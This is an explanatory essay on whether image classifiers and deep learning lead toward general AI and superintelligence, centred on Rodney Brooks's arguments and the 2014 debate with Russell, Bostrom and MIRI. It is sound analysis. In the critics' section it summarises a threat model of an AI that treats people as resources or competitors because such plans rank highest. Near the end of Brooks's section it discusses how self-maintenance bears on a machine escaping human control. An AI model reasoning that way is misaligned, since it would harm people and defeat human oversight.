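# Are Image Classifiers and Other Narrow AI a Path to Superintelligence?

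## What an image classifier does, and what is in dispute

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "salamander". Classifiers find faces in photographs and flag suspicious patches on medical scans. The accurate ones came out of deep learning, which trains networks of many layers by adjusting their numerical weights to reduce error on examples. Deep learning made classifiers far better in the early 2010s, and some people took the improvement as a sign that machines more capable than any person might be on the way. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, founder of Rethink Robotics, argued that this was plainly a mistake in his Robohub essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). His critics replied that he had misunderstood their worries.

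### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the brightness of its red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels high and 224 wide therefore contains 150,528 numbers, which the classifier passes through a series of layers.

The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network that won the ImageNet contest of 2012 had 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 pixels high, 11 wide and three colours deep, for a total of 363 weights per filter. The program lays a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the filter, such as an edge at a certain slant or a blob of one colour. The program then shifts the filter a few pixels and repeats the calculation until it has a map of where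 in the picture the pattern occurs. It also sets every negative sum to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

The second layer applies its own filters to the 96 maps, so it responds to combinations of edges and colours. Later layers respond to combinations of these patterns over larger and larger areas of the picture. The last layer computes a weighted sum for each label, which is that label's score.

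Scores can be any size, so a final step turns them into probabilities. The program raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a picture gets a score of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for salamander. Raising e to each score gives about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. The classifier's answer is "cat", the most probable label.

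### How training changes the weights

At the start of training the weights are random, so the answers are too. The engineers have a large set of pictures that people have already labeled correctly. For each picture they compute a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. If the picture above shows a cat, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34. If it showed a dog, the loss would be about 1.35, and for a salamander about 3.35.

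Calculus then gives the direction in which to move every weight. The slope of this loss with respect to each score is the probability the label received minus the probability it should have received. For the cat picture, that is 0.71 − 1 = −0.29 for cat, 0.26 for dog and 0.04 for salamander, so the loss falls if the cat score goes up and the other two go down. To get from scores to weights, the program works backwards through the layers with the chain rule. This is called backpropagation. Suppose a weight of 0.5 connects a feature to the cat score, and the feature has the value 2 in this picture. The slope for that weight is −0.29 × 2, or about −0.59 if the probability is not rounded first. With a step size of 0.01, training moves the weight to about 0.506.

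Training repeats this correction for millions of weights, usually averaging over a batch of pictures, and goes through the whole collection many times. Whatever the network uses to tell cats from dogs comes from adjusting the weights to lower the loss. Nobody writes down a rule for what a cat looks like. Engineers then test the network on pictures they kept out of training, and they don't change the weights in ordinary use.

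The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If a network puts 0.71 on "cat" for a picture of a cat, its loss is the same whether the remaining 0.29 is on "dog" or on "salamander". Nothing in the training signal marks cats as more similar to dogs than to salamanders, though a network may still group cats with dogs because they share fur, ears and legs. Brooks used these three animals on Robohub to argue that such a system has a category that correlates with cats but little idea of what a cat is.

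### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people labelled, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on part of it. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures with 1,000 possible labels. For each test picture a program could offer five labels, and the organisers counted an error if the right one was not among them. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry.

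The deep network attracted attention partly because a lead of nearly eleven points is very large in a contest of this kind. It had also learned its visual features from examples, while many competing methods used features that researchers had designed by hand and learned only how to combine them. On the test pictures from the 2010 contest, with five guesses per picture, a strong method using hand-designed features had an error rate of 25.7%, compared with 17.0% for the deep network. The network was still far from reliable, since it was wrong on 37.5% of those pictures when it had only one guess.

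The method also had little that was specific to photographs. Layers, a loss function and many examples can be used with other data too. On Robohub, Brooks mentions cat pictures alongside another use of the same advance, predicting from a temperature sensor which part of a jet engine is about to fail. Because the technique improves many narrow systems at once, it raises a larger question than a technique for naming animals would.

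### Narrow, general and superintelligent

Narrow AI means a system built or trained for one kind of task, such as an image classifier or a chess program. General AI means a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, including ones it was not built for. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrated this standard with an ordinary person, who can talk about almost any topic, play a variety of games, serve on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away. The same review said that researchers do not understand what they mean by "intelligence", which makes it hard to say when a machine has enough of it.

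Some writers prefer a test based on occupations. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The two tests can give different results, since many professions require hands and legs as well as a mind.

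Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual domains. As IEEE's *Hyper intelligence* points out, "nearly all" excludes systems that beat people only on a limited set of tasks. By this definition, neither a pocket calculator nor a classifier that identifies dog breeds better than any breeder is superintelligent.

A path from classifiers to superintelligence would have two stages, first from narrow to general AI and then from general AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom expects the second stage to be short, because a machine that is good at computer science could help design better machines. The dispute over classifiers is almost entirely about the first stage.

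Language models, multimodal models and agents hardly figured in the argument in 2014 but are now central to it. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, sound or video as input. An agent is a model that works on a task in a loop, repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result.

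### The dispute of 2014

Before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July, the physicist Stephen Hawking had written an article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warning against complacency about superintelligent machines. In the book, Bostrom compared humankind's position beside such a machine with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He asked whether the builders of the first such machine could set its starting conditions so that people would survive.

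Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made the subject front-page news with his answer to an audience question at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference on 24 October 2014. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports him saying that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was probably artificial intelligence. Most retellings left out the hedge. People remembered the line that Kedmey (2014) used in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk's call for an international framework of regulation got less notice.

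Brooks's essay came out about two and a half weeks later. It referred to prominent people "who are in tech but not AI" without naming them. He argued that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years, because people were confusing real progress in one part of AI with progress towards a machine that wants things and understands the world.

Three days after Robohub carried the essay, the website Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, a long talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), and invited scientists and writers, including Brooks and Russell, to comment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), which works on the safety of advanced AI, described the exchange as partly a discussion of Bostrom's points and partly a response to Musk and Hawking. Lanier, who had been chief scientist of a face-recognition company that Google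 bought, called pattern classification wonderful and useful. He objected to the story people tell about it, that such programs are all leading to the creation of a superior and dangerous form of life. Russell replied that the concern had always been machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of badly chosen goals, not consciousness. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, reprinted Russell's comment as a fair account of its own position.

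Hawking's best-known warning came later still, on 2 December, so Brooks cannot have been answering it. An interviewer had asked Hawking about his new speech software, part of which suggested the words he might want next. He said that such primitive forms of AI had been very useful, but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also gave the views of Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full artificial intelligence within a few decades and was fairly relaxed about it.

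How soon superintelligence might arrive and how dangerous it would be are separate questions, though the public argument tended to treat "soon" and "dangerous" as one opinion. Carpenter thought it would come fairly soon and probably go well, while Brooks thought it was centuries off and not worth worrying about. Bostrom was worried, but he wrote in The Conversation that he had no strong opinion about the date, and complained that reviewers seemed unable to imagine such a position.

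### Three meanings of "path"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "path", which people use for at least three different claims.

One claim is that a classifier becomes general if it has enough layers, pictures, labels and computing power. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because a larger version of the program described above gives better probabilities over a longer list of labels but still only assigns labels. Brooks denied the claim when he wrote that Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, would not by itself turn this advance into human-level intelligence. But it is hard to find anyone who held it. MIRI's January 2015 reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, protested that nobody was asking whether a conspiracy of robot vacuum cleaners and chatbots could take over the world.

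A more serious claim is that the method behind classifiers, suitably extended, leads to general systems. On this view, the classifier itself may be a dead end, but the layers, the loss and the step-by-step correction of weights carry over to networks with other designs and tasks. In 2014 this was an open question even among those who took superintelligence seriously. MIRI thought that general AI would probably require more powerful and more general versions of narrow methods, but that its techniques need not look like those of the day. Bostrom listed several routes (borrowing principles from the brain, working from pure mathematics, using brute computing power, copying a brain in detail, first making people cleverer) and said that nobody knew which would succeed first. Deep learning is closest to the route that borrows principles from the brain. Bostrom mentioned image recognition by name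 only in the brain-copying route, as a tool for tracing the connections between nerve cells in scanned slices. Unlike the literal claim, this one is also weakened by its vagueness, because "suitably extended" can cover almost anything. If a general system needs a dozen further inventions, the method behind classifiers deserves only part of the credit.

The remaining claim is that success at classification is evidence that general systems are near. This could be false even if the method eventually leads to such systems, since the remaining work might take two centuries. It could also be true if the method leads nowhere, because the same computers, money and talent that improved classifiers might soon produce general systems in a quite different way. Brooks's essay was mainly an attack on this claim. Lanier attacked it too, on more general grounds. He argued that it is absurd for travellers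 who do not know how far away their goal is to infer from their acceleration that they will soon arrive. The objection is a good one, but it supports less than Brooks wanted, because someone who does not know the distance cannot say whether the goal is near or centuries away.

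## Rodney Brooks's case against the path

Unlike Lanier's travellers, Brooks thought he had a fair idea of how far away the goal was, because he could name abilities that were missing and had spent decades trying to build some of them into robots. He has made this case in several versions since 1990, most recently in January 2026. The versions reach the same conclusion from different premises, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

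### The argument of 2014

Brooks wrote informally on Robohub, but his argument has roughly these steps:

1. Telling classes of input apart and fitting curves to data are only one part of intelligence.
2. Deep learning gives a machine this part. It does little to give the machine a grasp of what makes something a cat, which Brooks calls "catness". Nor does it supply aims, an explanation of how the machine reached an answer, or knowledge of what would follow if the answer were false.
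3. More computing power will not by itself supply these things.
4. A malevolent AI would need all of them. It would also need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outdo people's, and a deep enough understanding of people to outwit them.
5. So progress in classification is no reason to expect a malevolent AI soon.

If the first four steps are true, a malevolent AI needs more than better classifiers. These steps do not establish how much more it needs, or whether the rest will take five years or five hundred. To estimate this, Brooks relies on his own judgement of how hard the missing abilities are, which he supports with examples from robotics. Step 4 also covers only machines that mean harm, so it does not address Russell's worry about badly chosen goals.

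In 2014 Brooks thought that the Roomba, the vacuum cleaner from his earlier company iRobot, perhaps had more volition than any other robot in use. It comes out on schedule and finds its way around furniture that has been moved since its last visit. When its sensors pick up dirt rattling in the air flow, it circles over the spot until the noise falls below a set threshold. But it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle, whereas dogs and even sheep recognise people as a special kind of thing. It has no information about who made the dirt, who wants it gone, or even whether it is in a house. Baxter, the factory robot that Brooks's company then sold, was more aware of people and would back off after bumping into someone, but it still had no category that covered both the person in its way and the person who had trained it.

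His other example is a bird landing on a branch. People had flown winged machines for more than a century before researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT got one to land that way. Faster computers helped with the calculations, but the researchers also had to work out the mathematics of stall, in which a wing loses its lift. Brooks expected each requirement in step 4 to take much harder innovations than this.

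The bird illustrates step 3 well. The words "by itself" make the step hard to deny, but they also make it a minor obstacle, since nobody planned to rely on faster computers alone. Without those words, the step does not fit the history of classifiers. Brooks himself wrote in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), a short essay for Edge.org, that the new networks relied on massive computing power and very large data sets as well as on new scientific ideas.

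### Performance and competence

Most of the Edge essay is about the mistake of inferring a machine's competence from its performance. Brooks uses "performance" to mean doing one task well, and "competence" to mean the wider set of abilities that a person who did the task well would have. Someone who can say that a photograph shows a baby with a stuffed toy can also point to the baby and knows roughly where to hold a bottle to feed it, so it is reasonable to infer competence from performance in people. The same inference can fail badly for a machine built to do only that task.

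Brooks's clearest example was chess. A supercomputer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by the time of the essay dozens of laptop programs had higher ratings than any person had ever reached. These programs searched a tree of possible moves and replies and scored the resulting positions. The only explanation for a program's move was that it led to a part of the tree where the opponent had worse options, whereas a human player can explain why a certain type of move tends to be good and teach the idea to someone else. Brooks concluded that making the programs stronger had brought them no closer to competence at chess.

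He then applied the distinction to the baby photograph. An algorithm of the time could label it correctly, but had only a probability for each pixel being part of the baby. It had no rule that pixels at opposite edges of the picture could not belong to the same baby. One learned feature inside the network might respond to patches that look like eyes and another to patches that look like feet, but the network had no limit on how far apart eyes and feet can be. Brooks therefore expected the algorithm to label a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby", though a person would immediately see that it was a collage. A robot also could not use the algorithm to work out where to reach to pick the baby up or change its diaper.

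Most of this describes what the algorithms of 2014 could not do, and Brooks knew it might change. He mentioned work on giving networks a focus of attention and a consistent treatment of space, and said nobody knew how hard that would be. He also recalled that many researchers had once been wrongly sure that backpropagation had no future. His warning about inferring competence from performance would still apply to a better algorithm. Good performance at one task is weak evidence of competence, but it is not evidence of incompetence, so the distinction between the two gives a reason to test a system for other abilities but does not predict whether it will have them.

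History provides some support for the warning. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), Brooks recalls a program by James Slagle that did better than MIT undergraduates on a first-year calculus exam in 1961. No program resembling a general mathematician followed in the next few decades. Brooks argues that exams are designed for people, and that examiners assume without thinking about it that a person who passes will know other things too. This is a strong reason to discount a program's success on a single exam it was built to pass. It is a weaker reason when one system passes many different exams it wasn't built for, because that system lacks some of the narrowness that made Slagle's program misleading.

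Brooks made this confusion the third of seven errors in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). Another is treating future technology as magic, which he explained in an interview with the economist Russ Roberts (Econlib, 2018). Suppose someone brought Isaac Newton to the present and showed him an iPhone playing films and music. Newton worked out how a prism splits light into colours, but he would have no idea how the screen worked. He would not know that the battery runs down, and he might suppose that the phone could turn lead into gold. Brooks complained that Bostrom and others treat superintelligence the same way. Whenever he doubts that it could do something, they reply that it will be more powerful than he can imagine.

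Brooks fairly objects to a belief that no evidence could count against. But Newton would have been just as bad at listing what an iPhone cannot do, and a sceptic in his position would have ruled out much that the phone does easily. Brooks's argument is stronger when he asks for a mechanism. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) summarised his view that the leap from programs that recognise faces to general AI is not impossible, but that people who predict it and cannot explain where it will come from are making things up.

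### Perception and action as the basis of intelligence

Brooks's emphasis on bodies is older than deep learning. For its first decades, AI research relied heavily on symbols that programs combined according to rules. Given "every cat is a mammal" and "Fluffy is a cat", such a program concludes that Fluffy is a mammal. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* (2018), Brooks points out that the program would work just as well with "g0537" in place of "cat" and "g2536" in place of "Fluffy". The words mean something only to the person who reads the output. He compares the program to an alien with a Korean dictionary written entirely in Korean, who can look up every word but finds only more words. The program lacks what researchers call grounding, a connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for.

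As a remedy, Brooks proposed in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, not through typed input and output. Such a system needs no elaborate internal description of its surroundings, because it can look at them again whenever it needs current information.

Brooks supported his case with robots he had built. The first, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, a quarter as strong at twice the distance, and added up the forces to find which way to go. The second sent the robot in a random direction about every ten seconds, and the third steered it towards distant places. The lower layers kept working while the higher ones ran, so the robot avoided obstacles on its way. Brooks stressed that the seemingly purposeful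 behaviour of his robots came from simpler behaviours with no goals of their own.

He also argued from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago and people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving and sensing in a changing world is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once those abilities are in place. This inference is shaky because natural selection has no goal, so the long time before reasoning evolved is little evidence of how hard it would be for engineers to build. Brooks considered a rival reading, on which symbols were the key invention and AI could start directly with them. He rejected it because mobile robots that used symbols performed worse than his. The comparison was useful, but it covered a small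 number of robots in the 1980s.

Brooks says in a footnote to the 1990 paper that it has nothing to do with neural networks, and his argument applies awkwardly to classifiers. Unlike the program that reasons about Fluffy, a classifier starts from camera pixels, so its labels have some connection with the world. But it doesn't act on the world, so it never learns what its labels are useful for.

In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks cited the mathematician Alan Turing as a forerunner of his view. Turing wrote in 1948 that a machine would need a body to learn languages. He thought language learning depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be practical, and recommended starting with games and code-breaking. Brooks still values the connection. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that Brooks recently published a paper on embodied intelligence that he had written in 2011 for a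 conference on Turing's centenary. However, language models count against Turing's example, since they learned to use language without moving around.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, an early critic, argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed operating systems and databases as alternatives, where a program can act, get feedback and act again in a real environment, one that no researcher has simplified for an experiment. By 2018 Brooks had moved somewhat towards this position, and wrote about intelligent beings that might live either in the physical world or in "cyber space".

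### Seven hard problems and four children

The 2018 essays use two imaginary workers to show what a general system would have to do. One is a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. The other is a planner that might design a dialysis ward and needs no body. Brooks picked seven abilities that one or both would need and that AI could hardly manage at the time:

1. Perceiving the world properly. A vision system for cars took a stop sign with a few strips of black and white tape on it for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. People would notice that it was red, because human vision corrects for shadows and changing light. Brooks thought that networks trained on labelled pictures do not simply stumble on this correction.
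2. Handling objects. A gripper his company sold in 2017 had the same basic design as one he programmed at Stanford in the late 1970s, two parallel fingers that slide together and apart.
3. Reading a book. Writers leave out whatever they expect every reader to know.
4. Diagnosing and repairing things. He knew of no robot that would notice that the roof had blown off the house it was in.
5. Relating behaviour to maps, for instance by simulating how patients and staff would move around a ward that does not exist yet. He considered this the nearest to a solution.
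6. Writing or debugging a computer program.
7. Bonding with people.

For the sixth problem, Brooks ran a small experiment on two colleagues. He wrote a one-line routine in the programming language C, replaced every informative name with a single letter, and asked them what it did. One colleague ran tests on it and guessed that it walked along a linked list, a chain of items that each give the location of the next. The other worked out that it reversed such a list in place. Brooks said that no AI system could understand the routine even with the informative names restored, and that if one could, every programmer would already be using it.

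An early example of work on the seventh problem, bonding with people, is Kismet, a robot head that Brooks's student Cynthia Breazeal built in the late 1990s. It had movable eyes and ears, responded to tone of voice and followed movement. A man who knew nothing about Kismet talked to it and showed it his watch, and it looked at the watch. Kismet understood no English and spoke only nonsense syllables. Brooks took this as early progress on bonding, but it also shows how easily people infer competence from performance.

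Brooks preferred to measure progress by children's abilities rather than by contests. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018), he set four goals: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A two-year-old knows that an oddly shaped chair is for sitting on and that a rock can also serve as a seat. After seeing one drawing of a giraffe, she can recognise giraffes in photographs, as toys and in real life. A four-year-old can follow a conversation among several people and knows when a remark is meant for her. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks and safely pick up a cat.

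The eight-year-old can keep track of what other people believe. Psychologists test this by having a child watch someone see a toy in box A and then leave the room. The experimenter moves the toy to box B and asks the child where the absent person will look for it. A child who understands false beliefs says box A.

Brooks did not want the goals turned into tests, because researchers would learn to game them. He wanted the judges to be people who had spent a long time with both the machine and children of that age. The worry about gaming is reasonable, as his own account of exams shows. But without an agreed test, a sceptic can deny indefinitely that machines are competent. Several of his examples, such as the giraffe and the two boxes, are still easy to turn into experiments.

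The fourth essay also uses AlphaGo to argue that researchers should first build programs that look after their own needs and ensure their own continued existence. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go. Brooks recalls someone's remark that a cup of coffee supported Lee, while 200 engineers supported AlphaGo. The engineers found it processors, fed it Lee's moves, placed its stones on the board and restarted it when necessary. The program had no information that it was playing a game or that a physical world existed. Brooks called it "a super basket case". A Roomba looks after its own needs to a small extent when it finds its charger.

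Self-maintenance is a different demand from the other abilities. A system that answered every scientific question better than any scientist would greatly exceed people in nearly all intellectual domains, even if it needed engineers to keep it running. Self-maintenance matters much more to whether a machine could escape human control, the fear Brooks set out to answer in 2014.

### Common sense and causes

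Two other lines of argument reach similar conclusions without assuming that intelligence requires a body. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus start from ordinary questions. If you stick a pin into a carrot, does the carrot or the pin end up with a hole? Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? In the third essay, Brooks quotes them as saying that people need this sort of knowledge to read a sentence, interpret a picture or plan dinner. In a story where someone pulls the pin out of the carrot and "it had a hole", "it" could grammatically mean the pin, but readers assume it means the carrot without noticing the ambiguity.

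Brooks agrees, though not all his examples support the point. Google and Bing both correctly used different German verbs for a telephone that is working and an electrician who is working. He calls this a tiny, one-step version of common sense, and says that longer passages require combining many such pieces. He also doubts that people can write the knowledge down. On Robohub he described Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which had spent twenty years encoding common sense in millions of logical sentences. Researchers found it useful, but no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from it. Marcus proposes building in a set of basic modules, including representations of objects, places, causes and what things can be used for. He and deep learning enthusiasts disagree mainly about whether a network could learn all this from enough examples.

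The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives an independent reason to take Brooks's remark about counterfactuals seriously. Pearl separates what people can learn by observing, what they can learn by intervening, and what they can say about how things would have gone otherwise. For example, low barometer readings go with storms, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Pearl writes the probability of a storm when the reading happens to be low as P(storm | low), and the probability when someone forces the reading down as P(storm | do(low)). The two can differ greatly, and no number of recorded readings can show this without some assumption about what causes what. It is even harder to answer a counterfactual question, such as whether last night's storm would have come if the air pressure had stayed high.

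A classifier learns by observation, from pictures paired with labels. Pearl's argument therefore explains why more pictures might never give it the knowledge Brooks had in mind. The argument applies less directly to a system that can run experiments or read about other people's.

### Language models and robots in 2026

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), a yearly review of his own forecasts, Brooks extends the case to language models. He says that a language model gives something that sounds like an answer rather than an actual answer, because it has learned which word is likely to come next, not facts about the world. The first time he used ChatGPT, he was adapting a compiler to Apple's M1 chips and needed to know which library functions to call. It gave him detailed instructions with function names in the right style, but the functions did not exist. A person who wrote such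 instructions would almost certainly know the library, so ChatGPT's response is another example of performance without competence.

The example shows that fluent text can be wrong, but a network trained to predict words may still learn about the world, since knowing how things work often helps predict the next word. Brooks thinks that more training will not necessarily help, and that companies will have to surround language models with mechanisms that check and restrict them. Coding assistants are his example of success. He cites a report by Peter Norvig, formerly of Google, and acknowledges real progress in what he calls a "narrow use field".

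That is a considerable change from 2018, when Brooks listed writing and debugging programs among the seven things standing between AI and superintelligence and considered it about as far away as anything could be. If the ability counts as general before machines have it and as narrow afterwards, the list of hard problems can never get shorter. He could reply that today's assistants have only part of the ability, but then he would need to say which part is missing.

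Brooks is more consistent about ongoing existence. The only memory a language model can update, he writes, is the stretch of text it is working on. A home helper would have to know what is the same as yesterday, what has changed and what is likely to change tomorrow. He thinks this will take some memory for events and probably continuous updating of the model, and he says much work remains on both.

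Brooks has changed his view of internal models of the world. In 1991 he wrote that complete ones were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. By 2018 he thought that people diagnose faults by running rough simulations in their heads, and that a care robot would have to do the same. In the scorecard he calls the ambition to build "world models" probably reasonable, but complains that everyone means something different by the term. He mocks learning one from video games, which already contain a coded geometry and a physics engine that anyone could license. Researchers might still do this to test a method against a known right answer before trying it on problems that lack one.

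The part he cares about most concerns bodies. He repeats two definitions from 1991. A robot is situated if the here and now of the world directly influences its behaviour, and embodied if it has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither. A talking face that responds to a visitor's words and expression is situated but hardly embodied. A robot that someone throws in the air, and that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning, is embodied but not situated. The warehouse robots of his current company, Robust.AI, are both, because they avoid people and also respond to a light push on the handle however heavy the load. (He has a commercial interest in the comparison.)

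Brooks believes that current training methods ignore the forces and inertia of a robot's body or try to cancel them out, as if the robot were a character in a video game. The humanoid robots that dance and somersault on video have been trained for the specific floors and walls shown there, whereas a child of three or four can walk into a strange house, climb the stairs and get around the clutter without damaging anything. Brooks had earlier written on Robohub that nobody was really trying to connect a robot to a system with broad knowledge like IBM's Watson, which answered quiz questions. In 2026 he lists models that combine vision, language and action among the fashionable technologies of the day, so people are now trying, but he thinks they are going about it the wrong way.

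Even if Brooks is right about robots, the consequence for superintelligence is uncertain. Climbing stairs and helping someone out of a bath are not intellectual tasks, so a machine could fail at both and still meet the definition of superintelligence. Those failures matter here only if abstract thought depends on physical skill. Brooks made that claim in 1990, and of his claims it is the one that language models give the most reason to doubt.

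### Claims that experiment can check

Several of Brooks's claims are definite enough to test:

- A classifier will label a collage of baby parts "baby", because it does not check how the parts fit together.
- The categories that a classifier learns do not place cats closer to dogs than to salamanders.
- Networks trained on labelled photographs do not learn to correct for changes in light, so they miss the redness of a stop sign that people find obvious.
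- A network cannot learn a new kind of animal from one picture and then recognise it in other forms, as a two-year-old can.
- Language models cannot reliably combine many small pieces of common sense, and more training alone will not fix this.
- No AI system can explain a short, unfamiliar piece of code (a claim of 2018).
- Deep learning does not give a machine aims or intentions.
- Robots trained mainly on visual data will not come close to the dexterity of human hands.

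## The reply that intelligence needs neither human perception nor a will

Brooks's critics disputed his list of what a malevolent AI would need, rather than defending classifiers. They argued that a machine could be highly intelligent and dangerous without aims of its own or a humanlike grasp of the world, because what matters is how well it chooses its actions.

Russell argued this briefly on Edge.org. MIRI argued it at length in its reply to Brooks and to the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in October 2014. MIRI thought both men were imagining a film plot in which an AI becomes more human as it becomes more intelligent, acquires pride or resentment, and rebels. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI instead gets better at planning, which means finding sequences of actions and ranking them by their results, and at building and testing predictive models. Companies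 have commercial reasons to improve both abilities. The AI ends up treating people as resources or competitors simply because plans that do so rank highest.

### What the critics concede

Russell, Bostrom and MIRI do not claim that better image classifiers will turn into superintelligence. Russell is as wary as Brooks of reading too much into a classifier's success. In an interview for Aventine, he described tests in which a recognition system often did just as well when it received only a few pixels from around the edge of the picture, with no part of the object. The system had learned which backgrounds went with which objects in the training photographs. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Bostrom wrote that AI researchers have typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work robustly on real tasks, and have overrated their own favourite techniques.

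Brooks and his critics therefore disagree mainly about what follows from a point they share. Brooks concluded that people should relax, while his critics concluded only that classifiers are poor evidence about superintelligence, which is no more reason for calm than for alarm.

Their reply is easier to judge when split into three claims:

- Intelligence need not use human perception.
- Intelligence need not involve perception of any kind.
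- A machine can be dangerous without volition, that is, without aims of its own.

Russell and MIRI need to show only that intelligence requires neither human perception nor a will. They do not say that a machine could be intelligent without any input. It is easy to confuse "it need not see as we do" with "it need not perceive", but the arguments for the two claims are very different.

### Aeroplanes and birds

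The usual argument against the need for human perception is a comparison with flight. Aeroplanes have no feathers and do not flap, yet they fly faster than any bird. MIRI similarly says that advanced AI need not become human-like any more than a jet is bird-like. Rats provide a more direct example. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions that they learn some kinds of relationship much more easily by smell than through their other senses. An experimenter who tested rats only with pictures would therefore underrate them.

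In his 2018 essay on hard problems, Brooks imagined how "airplanes not birds" enthusiasts would respond to his argument that an AI system would need a great deal of human background knowledge to understand a book. They would say that superintelligences will read books written for superintelligences. Brooks replied that a real superintelligence should be able to understand anything humans can. He added that somebody has to write those other books, and their writers would first have to learn from human books.

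Brooks's answer about understanding is nearly true by definition, since a system that exceeds people in nearly all intellectual domains can presumably read. But it concerns what the system can do and leaves open how it does it. Brooks accepts elsewhere in the essay that AI systems may not have to work exactly as people do, as long as they have the same general competence. His answer therefore does not refute the comparison with aeroplanes, but adds a requirement that aeroplanes never had to meet. A jet counts as a flying machine even though it cannot land on a branch as a bird can.

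The answer about learning concerns the route to superintelligence. It is strong for a system that gets its knowledge from books and weaker for one that can practise. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any record of human games. Medicine and law lack Go's fixed rules and clear winner, though, so Brooks is probably right that human writing is hard to avoid in most fields. A system that has to learn from human books needs human knowledge, but whether it also needs human senses to use that knowledge is a separate question, on which blind people and text-only models provide evidence.

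Brooks has a better argument that machines that work with people need human-like perception. He describes a picture by Ted Adelson of MIT in which a cylinder casts a shadow over a checkerboard. Two of the squares are the same shade of grey, but people see one as black and the other as white because they allow for the shadow. Brooks counts this among perhaps a hundred tricks that have evolved in human perception. People can also tell from the sound of a telephone call that the caller is driving or standing in a large empty building, and can recognise a face in a picture less than 32 pixels across. If an old man forgets a word and says "That red one, over there!" to his care robot, the robot has to find the thing he sees as red, even if its camera records no red pixels there.

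In this case the robot has to know about human perception. But it could find the colour in some other way, for instance by shining a lamp of known colour on the object and measuring the reflected light. The example shows that the robot must agree with human judgements of colour, but not that it must reach them as people do. A system that designed proteins would have much less need to agree with human judgements of colour.

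### Moravec's paradox

Brooks supported his view of perception with the order in which abilities evolved. Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, used the same history in his book *Mind Children* (1988) to explain why computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, while it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. People call this Moravec's paradox because it reverses their sense of what is hard. Moravec argued that evolution has refined sensing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort. He thought abstract reasoning was so recent that people are still bad at it, and so they assume the task itself is hard.

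Moravec therefore agreed with Brooks that perception and movement are hard to build. But his paradox creates a problem for Brooks's 1990 claim that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can sense and move. Machines did calculus and played good chess without being able to do either, so those tasks do not depend on perception and movement. Brooks can reply that such programs were narrow. The reply has some force, because success at chess shows only that some intellectual tasks can be separated from perception, not that all can.

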